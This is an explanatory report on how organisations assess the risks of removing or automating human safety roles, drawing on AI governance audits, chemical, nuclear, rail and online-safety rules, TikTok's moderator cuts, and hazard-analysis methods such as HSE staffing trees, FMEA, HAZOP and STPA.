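Cristal's earlier difficulties may be common. In *Human Factors and automation*, a presentation from Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, Corbett (2015) called organisations' management of changes to automated systems "generally bad at best". Corbett led the laboratory's work on human performance, and his colleagues supported accident investigations, so he had good grounds for a judgement. But he gave no figures, and people who investigate accidents see more bad examples than good ones.

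### What auditors found in a tax office's register

Auditors can examine a risk register before anything has gone wrong, as the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) did in a 2025 audit of how the Australian Taxation Office governs its AI. In May 2024, the tax office was using 43 AI models it had built. Some of its AI assesses the risk that taxpayers are not complying with the law, so it is a kind of monitor, though it protects revenue more than safety.

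The tax office told the auditors that two risks in its enterprise risk register related to AI, but both covered data and analytics in general rather than AI specifically.

| | Failure to make good use of data and analytics | Misuse of data and analytics |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level | High | Medium |
| Level the office was willing to accept | Medium | Low |
| Controls listed | 9 | 17 |
| Controls directly about AI | 1 | 1 |
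| Effectiveness of that control | Insufficient evidence to rate | Insufficient evidence to rate |
| Review due | August 2024 | February 2024 |
| Review done | December 2024 | December 2024 |

Only two of the 26 controls dealt directly with AI, and the tax office recorded that it did not yet know whether either worked. Some risk templates instead instruct their users to assume that controls operate as intended.

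The register was less reliable on dates. For the first risk, it gave a treatment deadline of 31 December 2024, while the accompanying plan gave 31 December 2027. The tax office then told the auditors that it expected both risks to reach an acceptable level by the end of a strategy planned for 2029. The review of the second risk was ten months late, even though the office had concluded that AI carried the highest overall risk of all its data activities.

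The tax office had no central register for day-to-day operational risks, although staff could add them to the enterprise register. In April 2024, it told the auditors that the enterprise register contained no AI-related operational risks. It said that individual projects might be managing some, but did not identify any.

The control listed against misuse was a process for assessing each model's ethics, which was still being piloted when the tax office tried to rate it. The office had required ethics assessments for all its data work since January 2022, but in August 2024, 74% of the models in use lacked a completed assessment. That is about 32 models if the total was still 43. The office had also set up a panel for difficult ethical questions in November 2021, but nobody had convened it by April 2024.

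The ANAO also looked at the 14 models that the tax office built and put into use between July 2023 and May 2024, and found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring. If a model's performance had drifted, the office might not have noticed. These figures are more than two years old. The tax office agreed to all seven of the auditors' recommendations, including one to update its controls on misuse to reflect AI. It planned to introduce office-wide monitoring of its models by December 2026.

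One of the two risks concerns poor investment in data and analytics, and the other concerns unlawful or inappropriate use. Neither description mentions checks that a model has taken over from staff. The tax office may not have removed any such checks, or it may have recorded their loss as a staffing risk. The auditors' criteria covered the governance, development and monitoring of AI, so they had no particular reason to ask about removed checks. An auditor can easily spot a late review or an unrated control, but needs to know what staff used to do to notice that a risk is missing from the register.

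Other Australian agencies seem to have had even less in place. *AI governance in government*, a briefing by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, cites the audit office's figures for the year to June 2024. Of the 56 public bodies using AI, 36 had a policy on governing it and only 15 had a policy on assurance, meaning checks that the governance works.

### Seventeen risk assessments in the United States

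US federal agencies that oversee critical infrastructure, such as water and energy, had to assess the risks of AI in their sectors by January 2024. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed all 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and one subsector, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The agencies had submitted them as required, but none fully addressed the six activities that GAO regarded as the foundation of a risk assessment.

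According to FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government’s AI risk assessments, watchdog says*, 16 of the 17 agencies considered potential risks, but none measured both how much harm an event could do and how likely it was. Most agencies listed ways of reducing risk, but most did not connect these to particular risks. GAO judged that seven agencies had partly addressed this step and ten had not addressed it at all.

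Both omissions would make the loss of a safeguard hard to notice. On the earlier figures, removing the terminal's officer mainly makes a fire more likely, from 2.4% to about 9% a year. An assessment without likelihoods has nowhere to record that increase. If the assessors had also listed "night watch officer" in a general section on safety measures instead of beside the risk of fire, nobody removing the officer would know which risk to reconsider.

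The agencies were partly following guidance from the Department of Homeland Security, which had not asked them to measure harm and probability fully. The department issued a revised template, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover the likelihood of a risk. Officials planned another update in November 2024, before the next assessments were due in January 2025. GAO recommended that the department act quickly to close the remaining gaps, and the department agreed.

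These assessments by government agencies covered whole sectors, so they provide little evidence of how a single water company or power station keeps its register. They do show how one template can produce the same gap in many documents.

### Why accidents can't show how common the problem is

Inquiries follow accidents, so they cannot show how often organisations fail to record the removal of a safety role. Suppose 10,000 organisations each remove or merge such a role, a fifth of them skip assessing the change, and skipping the assessment makes a serious accident ten times as likely. About 70% of the serious accidents would then happen at organisations that skipped the assessment, even though only 20% of organisations skipped it.

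| | Changes | Chance of a serious accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment skipped | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| Assessment done | 8,000 | 0.2% | 16 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 56 |

If investigators examined all 56 accidents, they would find that organisations had skipped the assessment in 40 (71%). A reader of their reports might conclude that most organisations skip the assessment, although 80% in this example carry it out. The reader also could not tell whether skipping it is dangerous without knowing how many organisations skipped it and had no accident.

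The lists of accidents that safety specialists use have the same limitation. Braben and Morris cite four disasters to argue for assessing organisational change: Bhopal, Longford, Texas City and a 1992 fire at the British chemical company Hickson & Welch. At Hickson & Welch, a reorganisation left an inexperienced team to clean a vessel of unstable sludge, and five workers died. These disasters are good reasons to take such changes seriously, but the list leaves out the reorganisations that were not followed by an accident, and there must be a great many.

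Hindsight also makes this evidence harder to judge. At the end of 2004, the Texas City refinery had resolved only 33% of the action items from its incident investigations. With so many items open, investigators could probably have found a relevant warning after almost any accident. The open items on staffing are still useful evidence because they specified the control that was missing on the day of the accident, and more than one group of assessors had asked for it. A general complaint about being busy would have been weaker evidence.

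The audits avoid part of this problem because their subjects were not chosen in response to a disaster. The ANAO picked the tax office because it uses technology extensively, and the American auditors examined every assessment that the agencies had to submit. Their counts are therefore better evidence of how organisations document AI risks in general, but they measure the quality of documents and cannot show whether the gaps harmed anyone.

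The inquiries and audits also cover different things. The accidents at Longford and Texas City involved removed or merged roles and conventional monitoring equipment, while the audits involved AI but did not look for removed roles. The closest example of a merged role combined with AI is Uber's crash in Tempe, where the company had merged two jobs in a car driven by trained software, but this is only one case.

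None of these inquiries and audits counted how many of a set of removed safety roles appeared in a register. To do this, a researcher could use staffing records to draw a random sample of safety roles that organisations had removed or merged, then interview the people who had held them to list what they did. The researcher would then check whether the register, or a document it referred to, recorded the loss of each important duty. The interviews would be essential because job descriptions would leave out the same duties that the register is likely to miss.

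Cristal already collects part of this information. Each month it counts the organisational changes that went ahead without an assessment, which Braben and Morris call potentially the most direct measure of uncontrolled risk. Dividing that count by the total number of changes would give the site a rate. Texas City would have done well on that measure because it assessed both of its control room changes. Its problem would have shown up in a count of changes that went ahead before staff had completed the recommended safeguards.

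## Rules that require an assessment before a safety role changes

Cristal kept its two operating posts because its own procedure required managers to examine the plan to merge them before acting on it. In some industries, a regulator requires or recommends such an examination. The table compares five of these rules.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who assesses | What they must write down | Who can refuse the change |
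|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance for UK chemical sites | Any change to roles, staffing or structure that may affect a major hazard, even indirectly | The employer, with its staff and independent reviewers | Tasks before and after the change, decisions and reasons | Senior managers; regulators can prohibit the activity if safeguards are seriously deficient |
| Safety standard for US chemical sites | A staffing or budget change that alters process chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities | The employer | Effects on safety, and updated operating procedures | The employer; the regulator can issue a citation afterwards |
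| Licence condition for UK nuclear sites | Any change to structure or resources that may affect safety | The site's operator | A register of safety roles and, for the biggest changes, a case that risks will stay under control | The regulator, for the biggest changes |
| US train crew rule | A plan to run a train with fewer than two crew members, outside the exceptions | The railway | A risk assessment, sent with a petition | The regulator |
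| UK Online Safety Act | A significant change to a service's design or operation | The company | A record of the risk assessment | The company; the regulator can act afterwards |

### Chemical sites in Britain

Management of change, the procedure for assessing and approving a change before it happens, is routine for equipment. Changes to people's jobs usually get a less thorough assessment, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

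HSE's *Organisational change and major accident hazards* (2003), known as CHIS7, gives employers a three-step method. In the first step, preparation, the employer makes a senior manager accountable for the safety side of the change, involves the people whose work will change, and asks independent experts to challenge the plan. HSE recommends this challenge because managers who are enthusiastic about a plan, or under pressure to save money, find it hard to be objective.

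The second step is the risk assessment, which uses two methods. In mapping, the employer lists everyone the change affects and everything they do, including paperwork, communication and duties outside their daily work, such as a role in an emergency. The employer then compares the old organisation with the new one to find tasks that nobody has taken over, people with too much to do, and tasks that one person might have to do at the same time. In a scenario assessment, the employer examines how the new arrangement would handle foreseeable upsets and emergencies.

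The third step covers the change itself and the months that follow. The employer should not cut staff until it has completed the actions required by the assessment. It should start measuring things like overtime and maintenance backlogs before the change, to provide a baseline. HSE also advises a review six months to a year afterwards, because the effects can take time to appear, and says managers should be ready to reverse the change.

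At the fuel terminal, mapping would quickly show that somebody has to telephone the response team. It would reveal the checks on the technician only if somebody asked the watch officer about them. HSE warns that most sites depend on some unrecorded knowledge, relationships and activities, which a company can lose unless it talks to the people involved. A scenario in which vapour escapes at pump 6 while the technician is not answering her radio would probably also show that somebody has to check on her.

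CHIS7 is less helpful about automation. Its list of ten common kinds of organisational change includes downsizing, outsourcing and multi-skilling, but not automation. It mentions automation only as a possible remedy when an assessment finds that a change would increase risk, so the terminal's managers might see the software as part of the solution. Their plan still falls within CHIS7's broad definition, which covers any change that may affect control of the hazard, but they would have to notice that themselves.

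The guidance is not compulsory, but HSE tells employers that following it will satisfy their general legal duties. HSE also describes it as core guidance for sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 2015, which cover sites holding large quantities of dangerous substances. Sites with the largest quantities must also send the regulators a safety report, and review it when an organisational change could significantly affect their control of major accidents. For most changes, though, the employer decides whether its own plan is safe enough.

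### Chemical sites in the United States

The American rule is law, but it covers fewer kinds of change. For processes that use highly hazardous chemicals, a standard from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, requires a written procedure for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. The list does not include staffing.

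In *Management of Organizational Change* (2009), Fairfax, who ran OSHA's enforcement programs, explained to the agency's regional administrators when an employer has to manage a staffing change. For example, if an employer reduces the number of people operating a process, the remaining operators may be unable to follow the existing procedures. The employer therefore has to manage the change, perhaps by rewriting those procedures, and make sure the process stays safe in emergencies as well as normal running. The requirement also covers a budget cut that means the maintenance department will test or repair equipment less often, but not a change to office staff whose duties have nothing to do with operations or maintenance.

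A staffing change therefore triggers an assessment only if it changes one of the five listed things, so unwritten duties are easy to miss. If the terminal's operating procedure tells the night officer to telephone the response team, removing the officer changes a procedure. But managers could end the checks on the technician without noticing a change to any of the five if no procedure mentions her. The standard might not cover a similar terminal in the United States at all, because it exempts many flammable liquids kept in unpressurised tanks.

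OSHA does not approve changes in advance. Fairfax told inspectors to consider a citation when an employer makes a covered change without a written procedure, or when it reviews a change, identifies a hazard and then fails to take the necessary safety actions in good time. The second ground would be relevant to a case like Texas City, where BP's assessors recommended a second board operator and managers did not provide one for the startup.

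The memo remains on OSHA's website as the agency's interpretation. OSHA notes that interpretations cannot create new obligations, and Fairfax wrote that the memo did not add to the types of change the standard covers. An employer with a borderline case could therefore argue that the standard never mentions staffing.

### Nuclear sites and the baseline

A company that operates a nuclear installation in Britain needs a licence, and breaking a licence condition is an offence. Licence Condition 36 requires the company to control any change to its organisational structure or resources that may affect safety. Before making the most significant changes, it must show in writing that it will keep the risks under control during and after the change, and get the regulator's agreement. HSE was the regulator when it wrote CHIS7, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation has since taken over.

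HSE recommends that large employers keep a register of everyone with a role in controlling the major hazard, and of their tasks and responsibilities, so that they do not have to start from scratch with each change. Nuclear operators are legally required to keep one. The industry calls its version the nuclear baseline, and it lists the posts, numbers of people and skills that a site needs to stay safe.

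The terminal's risk register is organised by risk, which makes it hard to find everything that depends on the watch officer. A baseline lists each post with its safety duties, so a manager could look up "night watch officer" and see which duties somebody else would have to take over.

This works only for duties that somebody has entered. If the officer's entry said only "monitor cameras and gas alarms", the technician would be no safer than before. HSE advises employers to check periodically that such registers are complete. A full nuclear baseline would be excessive for a terminal with a small staff, but a page or two listing each post's safety duties would give its managers most of the benefit.

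### Train crews and track inspectors

In April 2024 the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, issued a rule requiring at least two crew members on most trains, effective that June. A railway that wants to run a train with one person, and does not qualify for an exception, has to send the FRA a petition that includes a risk assessment, and the FRA can refuse it. Freight railways opposed the rule, arguing that no evidence linked crew size to safety.

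The rule is easy to apply because its trigger is a number, so the railway doesn't first have to decide whether the second person matters to safety. Uber faced no such rule when it took the co-pilot out of its test cars.

Federal rules require people to inspect busy main railway lines by eye, typically twice a week. In 2025 the Association of American Railroads, the freight industry's trade body, asked the FRA to require fewer of these inspections for railways that also use automated systems, which measure the shape of the track from a moving train. In December 2025 the FRA allowed one visual inspection a week instead of two, a smaller cut than the industry had wanted.

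The automated systems should be better than a person at finding rails that have moved slightly apart. But an inspector may also notice a blocked drain or a tree that is about to fall, which the systems do not measure. The railways will still send an inspector once a week, so the added risk depends partly on how quickly such problems develop. Because the railways needed the FRA's permission, the FRA could consider this risk before the change and set conditions.

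### Online platforms

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 applies a similar idea to social media. Companies must assess the risk that their users will encounter illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, content that is harmful to children. Before making a significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation, they must also assess the effects of that change and keep a written record.

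Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *Meta and Tiktok lose High Court battle against Ofcom's regulatory data demands*). But companies do not need Ofcom's approval before they make a change.

The "operation" of a service seems broad enough to include the people who review its videos. The meaning of "significant" is less clear, because the Act does not define it. Ofcom publishes guidance, but the company makes the first decision about whether its plan needs an assessment. Slaughter and May, a law firm that summarised Ofcom's work at the end of 2025, advised companies to justify the risk levels in their assessments and to update them for new AI.

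### TikTok's London moderators

On 22 August 2025, TikTok told its trust and safety staff in London that it planned to cut hundreds of jobs. Many of those jobs belonged to content moderators, who watch videos and remove those that break the platform's rules. TikTok described the plan as part of a global reorganisation that would concentrate the work in fewer places and make more use of AI.

The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, said more than 400 jobs were threatened and warned MPs that up to 30 million users could be at risk. On 28 October Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to TikTok. She asked whether it had assessed the risk to users, how the threatened jobs supported moderation, and whether outside companies would take over the work, The Independent reported. She also pointed out that TikTok had told the committee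 six months earlier how important its human moderators were.

Her questions closely resemble HSE's mapping exercise. To answer them properly, TikTok would have had to list what the moderators did and say who or what would do each task afterwards.

TikTok replied on 7 November that evidence showed the cuts would improve the "efficacy of moderation", but it did not share its data or its risk assessment, according to MLex's *UK committee accuses TikTok of secrecy about AI use in content moderation* (2025). Onwurah called it "deeply concerning" that the company had failed to show that users would not face greater risks, Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025) reported.

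TikTok may have done a thorough assessment and preferred to keep it private, so its refusal does not prove that it skipped the assessment. But the MPs could not tell whether it had done one, and time was short. The reply came 11 weeks after the announcement, and about 400 moderators had lost their jobs by Christmas, according to Antena 3's *Cea mai periculoasă muncă de pe internet*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage.

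A strong argument for automating moderation is that it can reduce the time people spend looking at child abuse, executions and self-harm. TikTok said that its use of AI had cut moderators' exposure to graphic content by 76% in a year.

The plan also started an employment dispute. TikTok announced it a week before staff were due to vote, on 29 August, on whether to form a union. Wootton-Cane's *Why UK TikTok employees are considering legal action as whistleblowers speak out* describes a legal letter in which two moderators claimed that TikTok had dismissed them unfairly for trying to unionise. Former staff then took a case to an employment tribunal, and TikTok called it baseless. If the moderators are right, the company had a reason for the cuts that no assessment of its AI would cover.

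TikTok made further cuts in August 2026, when it began offering redundancy agreements in Dublin, with a net loss of about 300 jobs after the creation of 320 new ones, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). TikTok assigns videos to moderators by language, not by region (Mediafax, *Inteligența artificială va decide ce vezi pe internet*). Cutting English-speaking moderators in Dublin could therefore affect what people in Britain see, which a company would miss if it assessed only its British staffing.

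In February 2026 Ofcom ordered several platforms, including TikTok, Meta and X, to supply detailed data on harmful content and how many users encounter it. The three companies challenged the orders, and the High Court rejected their case on 30 October. Ofcom was not simply responding to the London cuts, since the orders also went to companies other than TikTok, but the data could help show whether TikTok's moderation had become worse.

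### Why the 97% figure does not count misses

*TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, and that the company says automated technology removed over 97% of them. The volume is impressive, because no company could hire enough people to find that many videos by hand.

But the figure is a share of the videos that TikTok removed, so it would be the same however many harmful videos TikTok missed.

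It can even improve when moderation gets worse. In this invented example, users upload 1,000 harmful videos, and the company then cuts most of the moderators who catch what the software misses.

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Software removes | 776 | 776 |
| Moderators remove | 24 | 4 |
| Nobody removes | 200 | 220 |
| Automated share of removals | 97% | 99.5% |
| Share of harmful videos missed | 20% | 22% |

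The automated share rises from 97% to 99.5%, even though the software has not improved and users see more harmful videos. The share would reach 100% if the company dismissed every moderator.

The remaining 3% may also matter more than it appears to. It would have been up to 5.6 million videos that quarter. These could include many of the hardest cases, such as videos that depend on slang or context, because the software would already have removed the obvious ones. The percentage also gives a mildly offensive clip the same weight as a livestreamed suicide.

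TikTok has published a second figure: 99% of the content its AI removed came down before any user reported it. This helps in judging speed, but like the first figure, it covers only content that the AI found.

To estimate misses, a company could have trained reviewers check a random sample of video views. If 30 views in a sample of 10,000 were of harmful videos, the rate would be about 0.3% of views, and the company could track it before and after a staffing cut. The London team included quality assurance staff as well as moderators, so a company making similar cuts should first decide who will measure the results.

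Surveys of users are a rougher check. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom Issues First Statutory Report On Child Safety* (2026) describes Ofcom's evidence that most children in the UK had encountered harmful content online within a four-week period. The proportion did not change significantly in the nine months after new child safety duties took effect in July 2025. These results reflect content that moderation missed, but they cover the internet as a whole, so they cannot show whether TikTok's cuts made any difference.

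### Ofcom drops its plan for human moderators on livestreams

Livestreams are difficult to moderate because the harm can happen while people are watching. Ofcom's *Pushing platforms to go further* (June 2025) proposed several measures, including some to stop adults from grooming children through livestreams. One proposal would have required platforms to have human moderators available to review livestreams. It would have been a rare rule requiring an online company to keep people in a safety role.

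Ofcom dropped its plan to require platforms to have human moderators for livestreams in November 2026 because it was "uncertain" whether the requirement would be effective, according to LBC's *Ofcom scraps plans to require platforms to have human moderators for livestreams*. It also dropped a proposal to restrict certain features when children are livestreaming. Ofcom said it had looked at both proposals again because of the responses it received and because, from spring 2027, a planned government ban will keep children under 16 off some social media sites. The government also plans to restrict livestreaming by default for 16- and 17-year-olds.

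Andy Burrows, who runs the Molly Rose Foundation, called the decision "astonishing". The charity was set up in memory of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after viewing harmful content. Burrows argued that the decision would leave 16- and 17-year-olds with weaker protection and lead technology companies to think that enforcement of the Act was on hold. Ofcom had tried to prevent that impression. In August, its head of online safety told companies in an open letter, *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance* (Griffiths, 2026), that the planned ban had not changed their existing obligations.

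Ofcom's doubt about effectiveness is reasonable, because people are poor at watching for rare events and a moderator cannot watch thousands of livestreams at once. But a moderator may be much better at responding to alerts than at searching for danger. Ofcom is keeping its proposal that users should be able to report imminent physical harm on a livestream. It called this "a step in the right direction" and acknowledged that more would be necessary. A person or software will still have to act on those reports within minutes.

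In the same package, Ofcom required more automated monitoring. LBC's *Users who generate, upload or share child sexual abuse material* reports that file-sharing services and the largest social media platforms will have to use software that looks for previously unknown images of child sexual abuse. More services will also have to use hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* reports that hash matching can block these images without anyone having to look at them, and that the new duties should begin in early 2027 if Parliament approves them.

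Ofcom will require some automated monitors, which are sensible uses of software, but will leave companies to decide whether to have people watching livestreams. A company that already has human moderators doing this would still need to assess their removal if it counted as a significant change.

Ofcom has recommended stronger protection for children against material that stigmatises people's bodies or promotes depression. The law firm Lewis Silkin expects that companies may need more human moderators for this, because whether such a post is harmful often depends on its context.

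### Who decides that a change counts?

TikTok called its plan a reorganisation, the moderators called it an attack on their union, and the MPs treated it as a safety matter. The Online Safety Act required an assessment only if the change was significant, and TikTok was the first to judge whether it was.

The chemical rules have the same weakness. A personnel manager who sees cutting a night post as a payroll matter will not look up a safety rule. Fisher Phillips' *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery* offers a lawyer's guess, not a survey finding, that fewer than one in ten safety and human resources professionals have read OSHA's memo on organisational change. The guess is plausible, because a personnel manager is unlikely to come across the memo by chance.

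A precise trigger, such as the number of crew on a train, avoids the problem only for the roles it names. A regulator could not write a separate rule for every role, such as night officer, lifeguard or moderator, and a fixed number might prevent a company from adopting a safer arrangement.

HSE takes a broader approach, saying that a company's policy should ideally cover all organisational changes, because even those with no obvious connection to safety may affect it indirectly. Most would need only a brief assessment. The risk is that people treat the assessment as another form to fill in, as happened at Cristal.

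The terminal could start by asking, on both the staffing form and the IT form, whether anyone whose job will change watches for danger, responds to it or checks on other people. If the answer was yes, the plan would go to the safety department before anyone approved it. The watch officer should answer the question too, because the personnel manager may not know about the technician at the far pump.

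## Methods for finding the new risks before the change

If the forms work as intended, the terminal's safety department receives the plan before the watch officer is replaced. The department then has to find out what the officer does, how the new arrangement could go wrong, and how often it would. It needs more than one method to do this.

### Watching the officer work

Task analysis breaks a job into the separate things a person does and records what prompts each one, what information it needs and how long it takes. An analyst could begin by sitting with the officer for a few nights and writing everything down. Part of one night's log might look like this.

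| Time | What the officer does | In the written procedure? | Who would do it after the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:10 | Hears a gas alarm, checks the camera and finds a spill at pump 2 | Yes | Software and supervisor |
| 23:40 | Notices that a driver is unsteady on his feet and stops him loading | No | Nobody |
| 01:15 | Radios the technician, gets no answer and walks to the far pump | No | Nobody |
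| 02:30 | Wipes a spider's web off camera 17 | No | Nobody |
| 05:50 | Warns the morning shift that pump 4 has been dripping | No | Nobody |

The spider's web matters because the new monitoring software needs a clean lens, and the plan would remove the person who cleans it.

Observation has limits, though. Brabazon and Conlin (2001), in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*, reviewed nearly a dozen ways of studying control room work. They judged that direct observation reveals obvious issues but is not rigorous, and that an observer is unlikely to see the rare, busy emergencies that matter most. If vapour escapes on three nights a year, an analyst who watches for five nights has about a 4% chance of seeing it. The officer may also do more rounds than usual while being watched.

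Talking through an emergency fills some of this gap. The analyst describes a scenario, such as a leak at pump 6 at three in the morning, and the officer walks around the site explaining each step of the response. Brabazon and Conlin also provide interview questions, such as whether the job description matches what the person really does. They count extra roles, such as first aider or search and rescue team member.

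The analyst should talk to officers from several shifts. One may walk to the far pump every two hours, another may radio the technician at midnight, and a third may never have thought to check on her. If an officer doesn't check on her, she is already unprotected on some nights, and the managers must fix this whether or not they buy the software.

The results should also influence which tasks the terminal gives to the software. Corbett, whose presentation draws on guidance for nuclear inspectors, lists quick recovery from a problem among the tasks that need particular scrutiny when assigned to a person. He adds that people often assume this is the operator's role. The terminal's plan relies on a supervisor for it, who may be asleep when the alert arrives.

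### The HSE staffing assessment

Brabazon and Conlin did their review for HSE, which had noticed chemical sites cutting their operating teams and wanted a practical way to check whether enough people remained. The method they developed is more than 20 years old, but HSE lists it as essential guidance for assessing staffing levels before and after a change. It shows when a site has too few people to control a process safely, but not how many it needs. A site that fails the assessment may be able to fix the problem with better equipment or a different division of tasks.

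The assessors begin with specific emergencies and, for each one, write down where everybody is at the start and how long the site has before the situation becomes unrecoverable. They then work through eight decision trees of mostly yes-or-no questions, three on whether anyone would detect the problem in time and five on whether people could diagnose it and make the site safe.

One of the trees covers an empty control room. The assessors establish where the operator goes, the longest time they are away, and whether an emergency could become unrecoverable in that time. They also consider what would happen if the operator were delayed or fell over, how an alarm would reach the operator outside, and whether there is a backup.

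This tree could expose a weakness in the terminal's existing arrangement. Suppose walking to the far pump takes the officer away for 20 minutes, and vapour could reach a running engine in 10. If the officer's radio doesn't carry the gas alarms, the terminal fails the assessment before it has changed anything. The same question about where the operator goes would also reveal the visits to the technician, even if no procedure mentions them.

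The proposed arrangement also fails the assessment. The control room would be empty all night, alerts would go to one phone, and nobody would answer if that phone was off. A second person on call might be enough to pass, but the assessors would need evidence that alerts reliably reach one of the two people in time. Brabazon and Conlin warn against overconfidence here, and regard a human failure rate of one in 1,000 as exceptional performance on a complex task.

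One of the six principles the trees test is that operators should be free to concentrate on making the plant safe while other people summon help. The supervisor at home would have to judge the alert, telephone the response team, get the drivers to stop loading and find out where the technician is, and could not do all of this at once, even with the authority to do it.

After the trees, the assessors use eleven "ladders", scales from poor practice to best practice. Each has a line between acceptable and unacceptable practice. A site cannot claim a rung unless it fully meets that rung and every rung below it, so an excellent training programme cannot make up for a missing basic one.

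The lowest acceptable rung on the teamwork ladder requires support staff available within the production area and a clearly identified person to set priorities. A site two rungs lower has support staff on call and assumes they will arrive in time. The terminal would probably be on that lower rung, since its only support would be at home.

For a planned change, Brabazon and Conlin recommend assessing the existing arrangement and the proposed one, then revising the plan until it rates at least as well as the existing one. They also recommend repeating the assessment within six months of the change. They estimate that a group needs about 45 minutes for each emergency and an hour for each ladder. With six emergencies and eleven ladders, the terminal would therefore need about 15 hours of meetings, plus time to prepare and write up the results.

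### What the staffing assessment found in practice

In a trial at a chemical site, assessors using the trees found that a contractor who caused a toxic gas leak might go to the control room to report it and find nobody there, because the operator worked alone and was often outside. At induction, the site told contractors to call security instead. The two contractors the assessors questioned both knew this, but the site still decided to put up a reminder in the control room and add the question to its weekly checks.

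In the trials, control room operators completed the trees, but other employees, including people who had been operators only a few years earlier, said they were not close enough to the work. The terminal should carry out the assessment before the officer leaves, because a former officer may no longer remember enough.

Brabazon and Conlin concluded that the method was practical and hard to manipulate, but they were judging their own work, and their trials covered only a sample of emergencies. At an industry seminar, one participant called the method very subjective and dependent on the assessor, and others were unsure whether it would find every unacceptable risk.

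In *Assessing Longford Gas Plant 1 Staffing Arrangements*, Conlin and O'Meara (2004) later applied the method to Longford, the Australian gas plant where Esso had moved its engineers to Melbourne. Using evidence from the Royal Commission, they found that the plant did not fully meet any of the six principles. On one shift the control panel operator received 8,500 alarms, or about 12 a minute. During the fire, he had to leave the control room to activate the emergency shutdown, and heat and smoke kept him from reaching other switches.

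This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Conlin and O'Meara already knew the outcome. They also note that the Commission concentrated on what had gone wrong, and that its evidence was not detailed enough to trace any single emergency through the trees. Their results show that the method covers problems like Longford's, but can't show that assessors would have acted on those problems in 1997.

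The original method was written with little automation in mind. The Energy Institute's *Safe Staffing Arrangements* (2004), a user guide from a professional body for the energy industry, adds a ladder for automated plant, with separate questions for operators and managers. The terminal would need that ladder because the original eleven are mainly about people.

### Starting from the parts: FMEA and HAZOP

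In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the parts of a system, the ways each part can fail, and the effects of each failure. A version called FMECA also ranks the failures by how serious and how likely they are. At the terminal, a camera could freeze, get dirty or turn in the wind. In each case, the software would detect no vapour and nobody would know. An FMEA would lead the team quickly to row T-31, the monitor outage.

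Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) would be much less likely to lead analysts to the technician, because no part of the new system has the job of checking on her, so no part fails when nobody does. FMEA can also miss an accident in which every part works but the supervisor has no authority to stop the loading.

The team could get more from FMEA by also analysing the old arrangement, with the officer as one of its parts. "Officer does not visit the far pump" would then be a failure, and an injured technician would be its effect. But the team would already have to know about the visits, perhaps from watching the officer work.

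A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what each part of a process is supposed to do. The team goes through a drawing of the plant section by section and combines each intended action with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "late" and "other than". For a pipe, "more flow" might mean an overfilled tanker. For the terminal's alerts, the guide words might produce the following:

- **No alert:** the camera has frozen, or the phone is off.
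- **More alerts:** fog sets off hundreds in one night, and the supervisor mutes the phone.
- **Late alert:** the vapour reaches an engine first.
- **Other than the right alert:** the message names pump 2, but the leak is at pump 6.

"More alerts" is useful because an FMEA team might overlook it. A flood of false alerts doesn't require anything to break.

A HAZOP depends heavily on the drawing, which shows pipes and signals but usually not an officer's walk to the far pump. Brabazon and Conlin claim that their own method has the advantage of examining how a control room really operates, rather than a "frozen" drawing or procedure. Still, a good HAZOP team can evidently look beyond the drawing. Brabazon and Conlin report that a recent HAZOP at one of their trial sites had already found the same problem as the trees: it was unclear how anyone would detect an alarm or a gas leak if the lone operator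 was incapacitated at night.

### Starting from the harm: STPA

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) reverses FMEA's approach by starting with the harm the team wants to prevent. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages, which the terminal could apply as follows.

1. **List the losses and the hazards that lead to them.** One loss is that somebody dies. The hazards include vapour near a running engine, and an injured worker whom nobody knows about.
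2. **Draw who controls what.** The team draws arrows for instructions, such as the officer telling a driver to stop, and for the information that comes back. In the new arrangement, the arrow from the officer to the technician has nobody at its start.
3. **Work out how each instruction could be unsafe.** STPA calls these instructions control actions. The team considers what happens if someone does not give one, gives one that causes harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lets it last too long or end too soon.
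4. **Find out why that might happen.** The supervisor might not telephone the response team, for example, because the last 40 alerts were all fog.

The third stage produces a table like this one.

| Control action | Not given | Given, and causes harm | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the response team | Nobody goes to the leak | The team goes out for fog and is not free for a real leak | The team arrives after the vapour ignites | The caller hangs up before giving the location |
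| Tell the drivers to stop loading | Fuel keeps flowing | Drivers start their engines to leave, and ignite the vapour | The order comes after ignition | Loading restarts before the vapour has cleared |
| Check on the technician | She lies injured until morning | The radio call distracts her on a ladder | The check comes hours after her fall | Checks end at midnight, but she works until three |

Some of these cells could be hard to find with FMEA. If the drivers start their engines when the supervisor tells them to stop loading, everybody has followed a sensible instruction and no equipment has failed.

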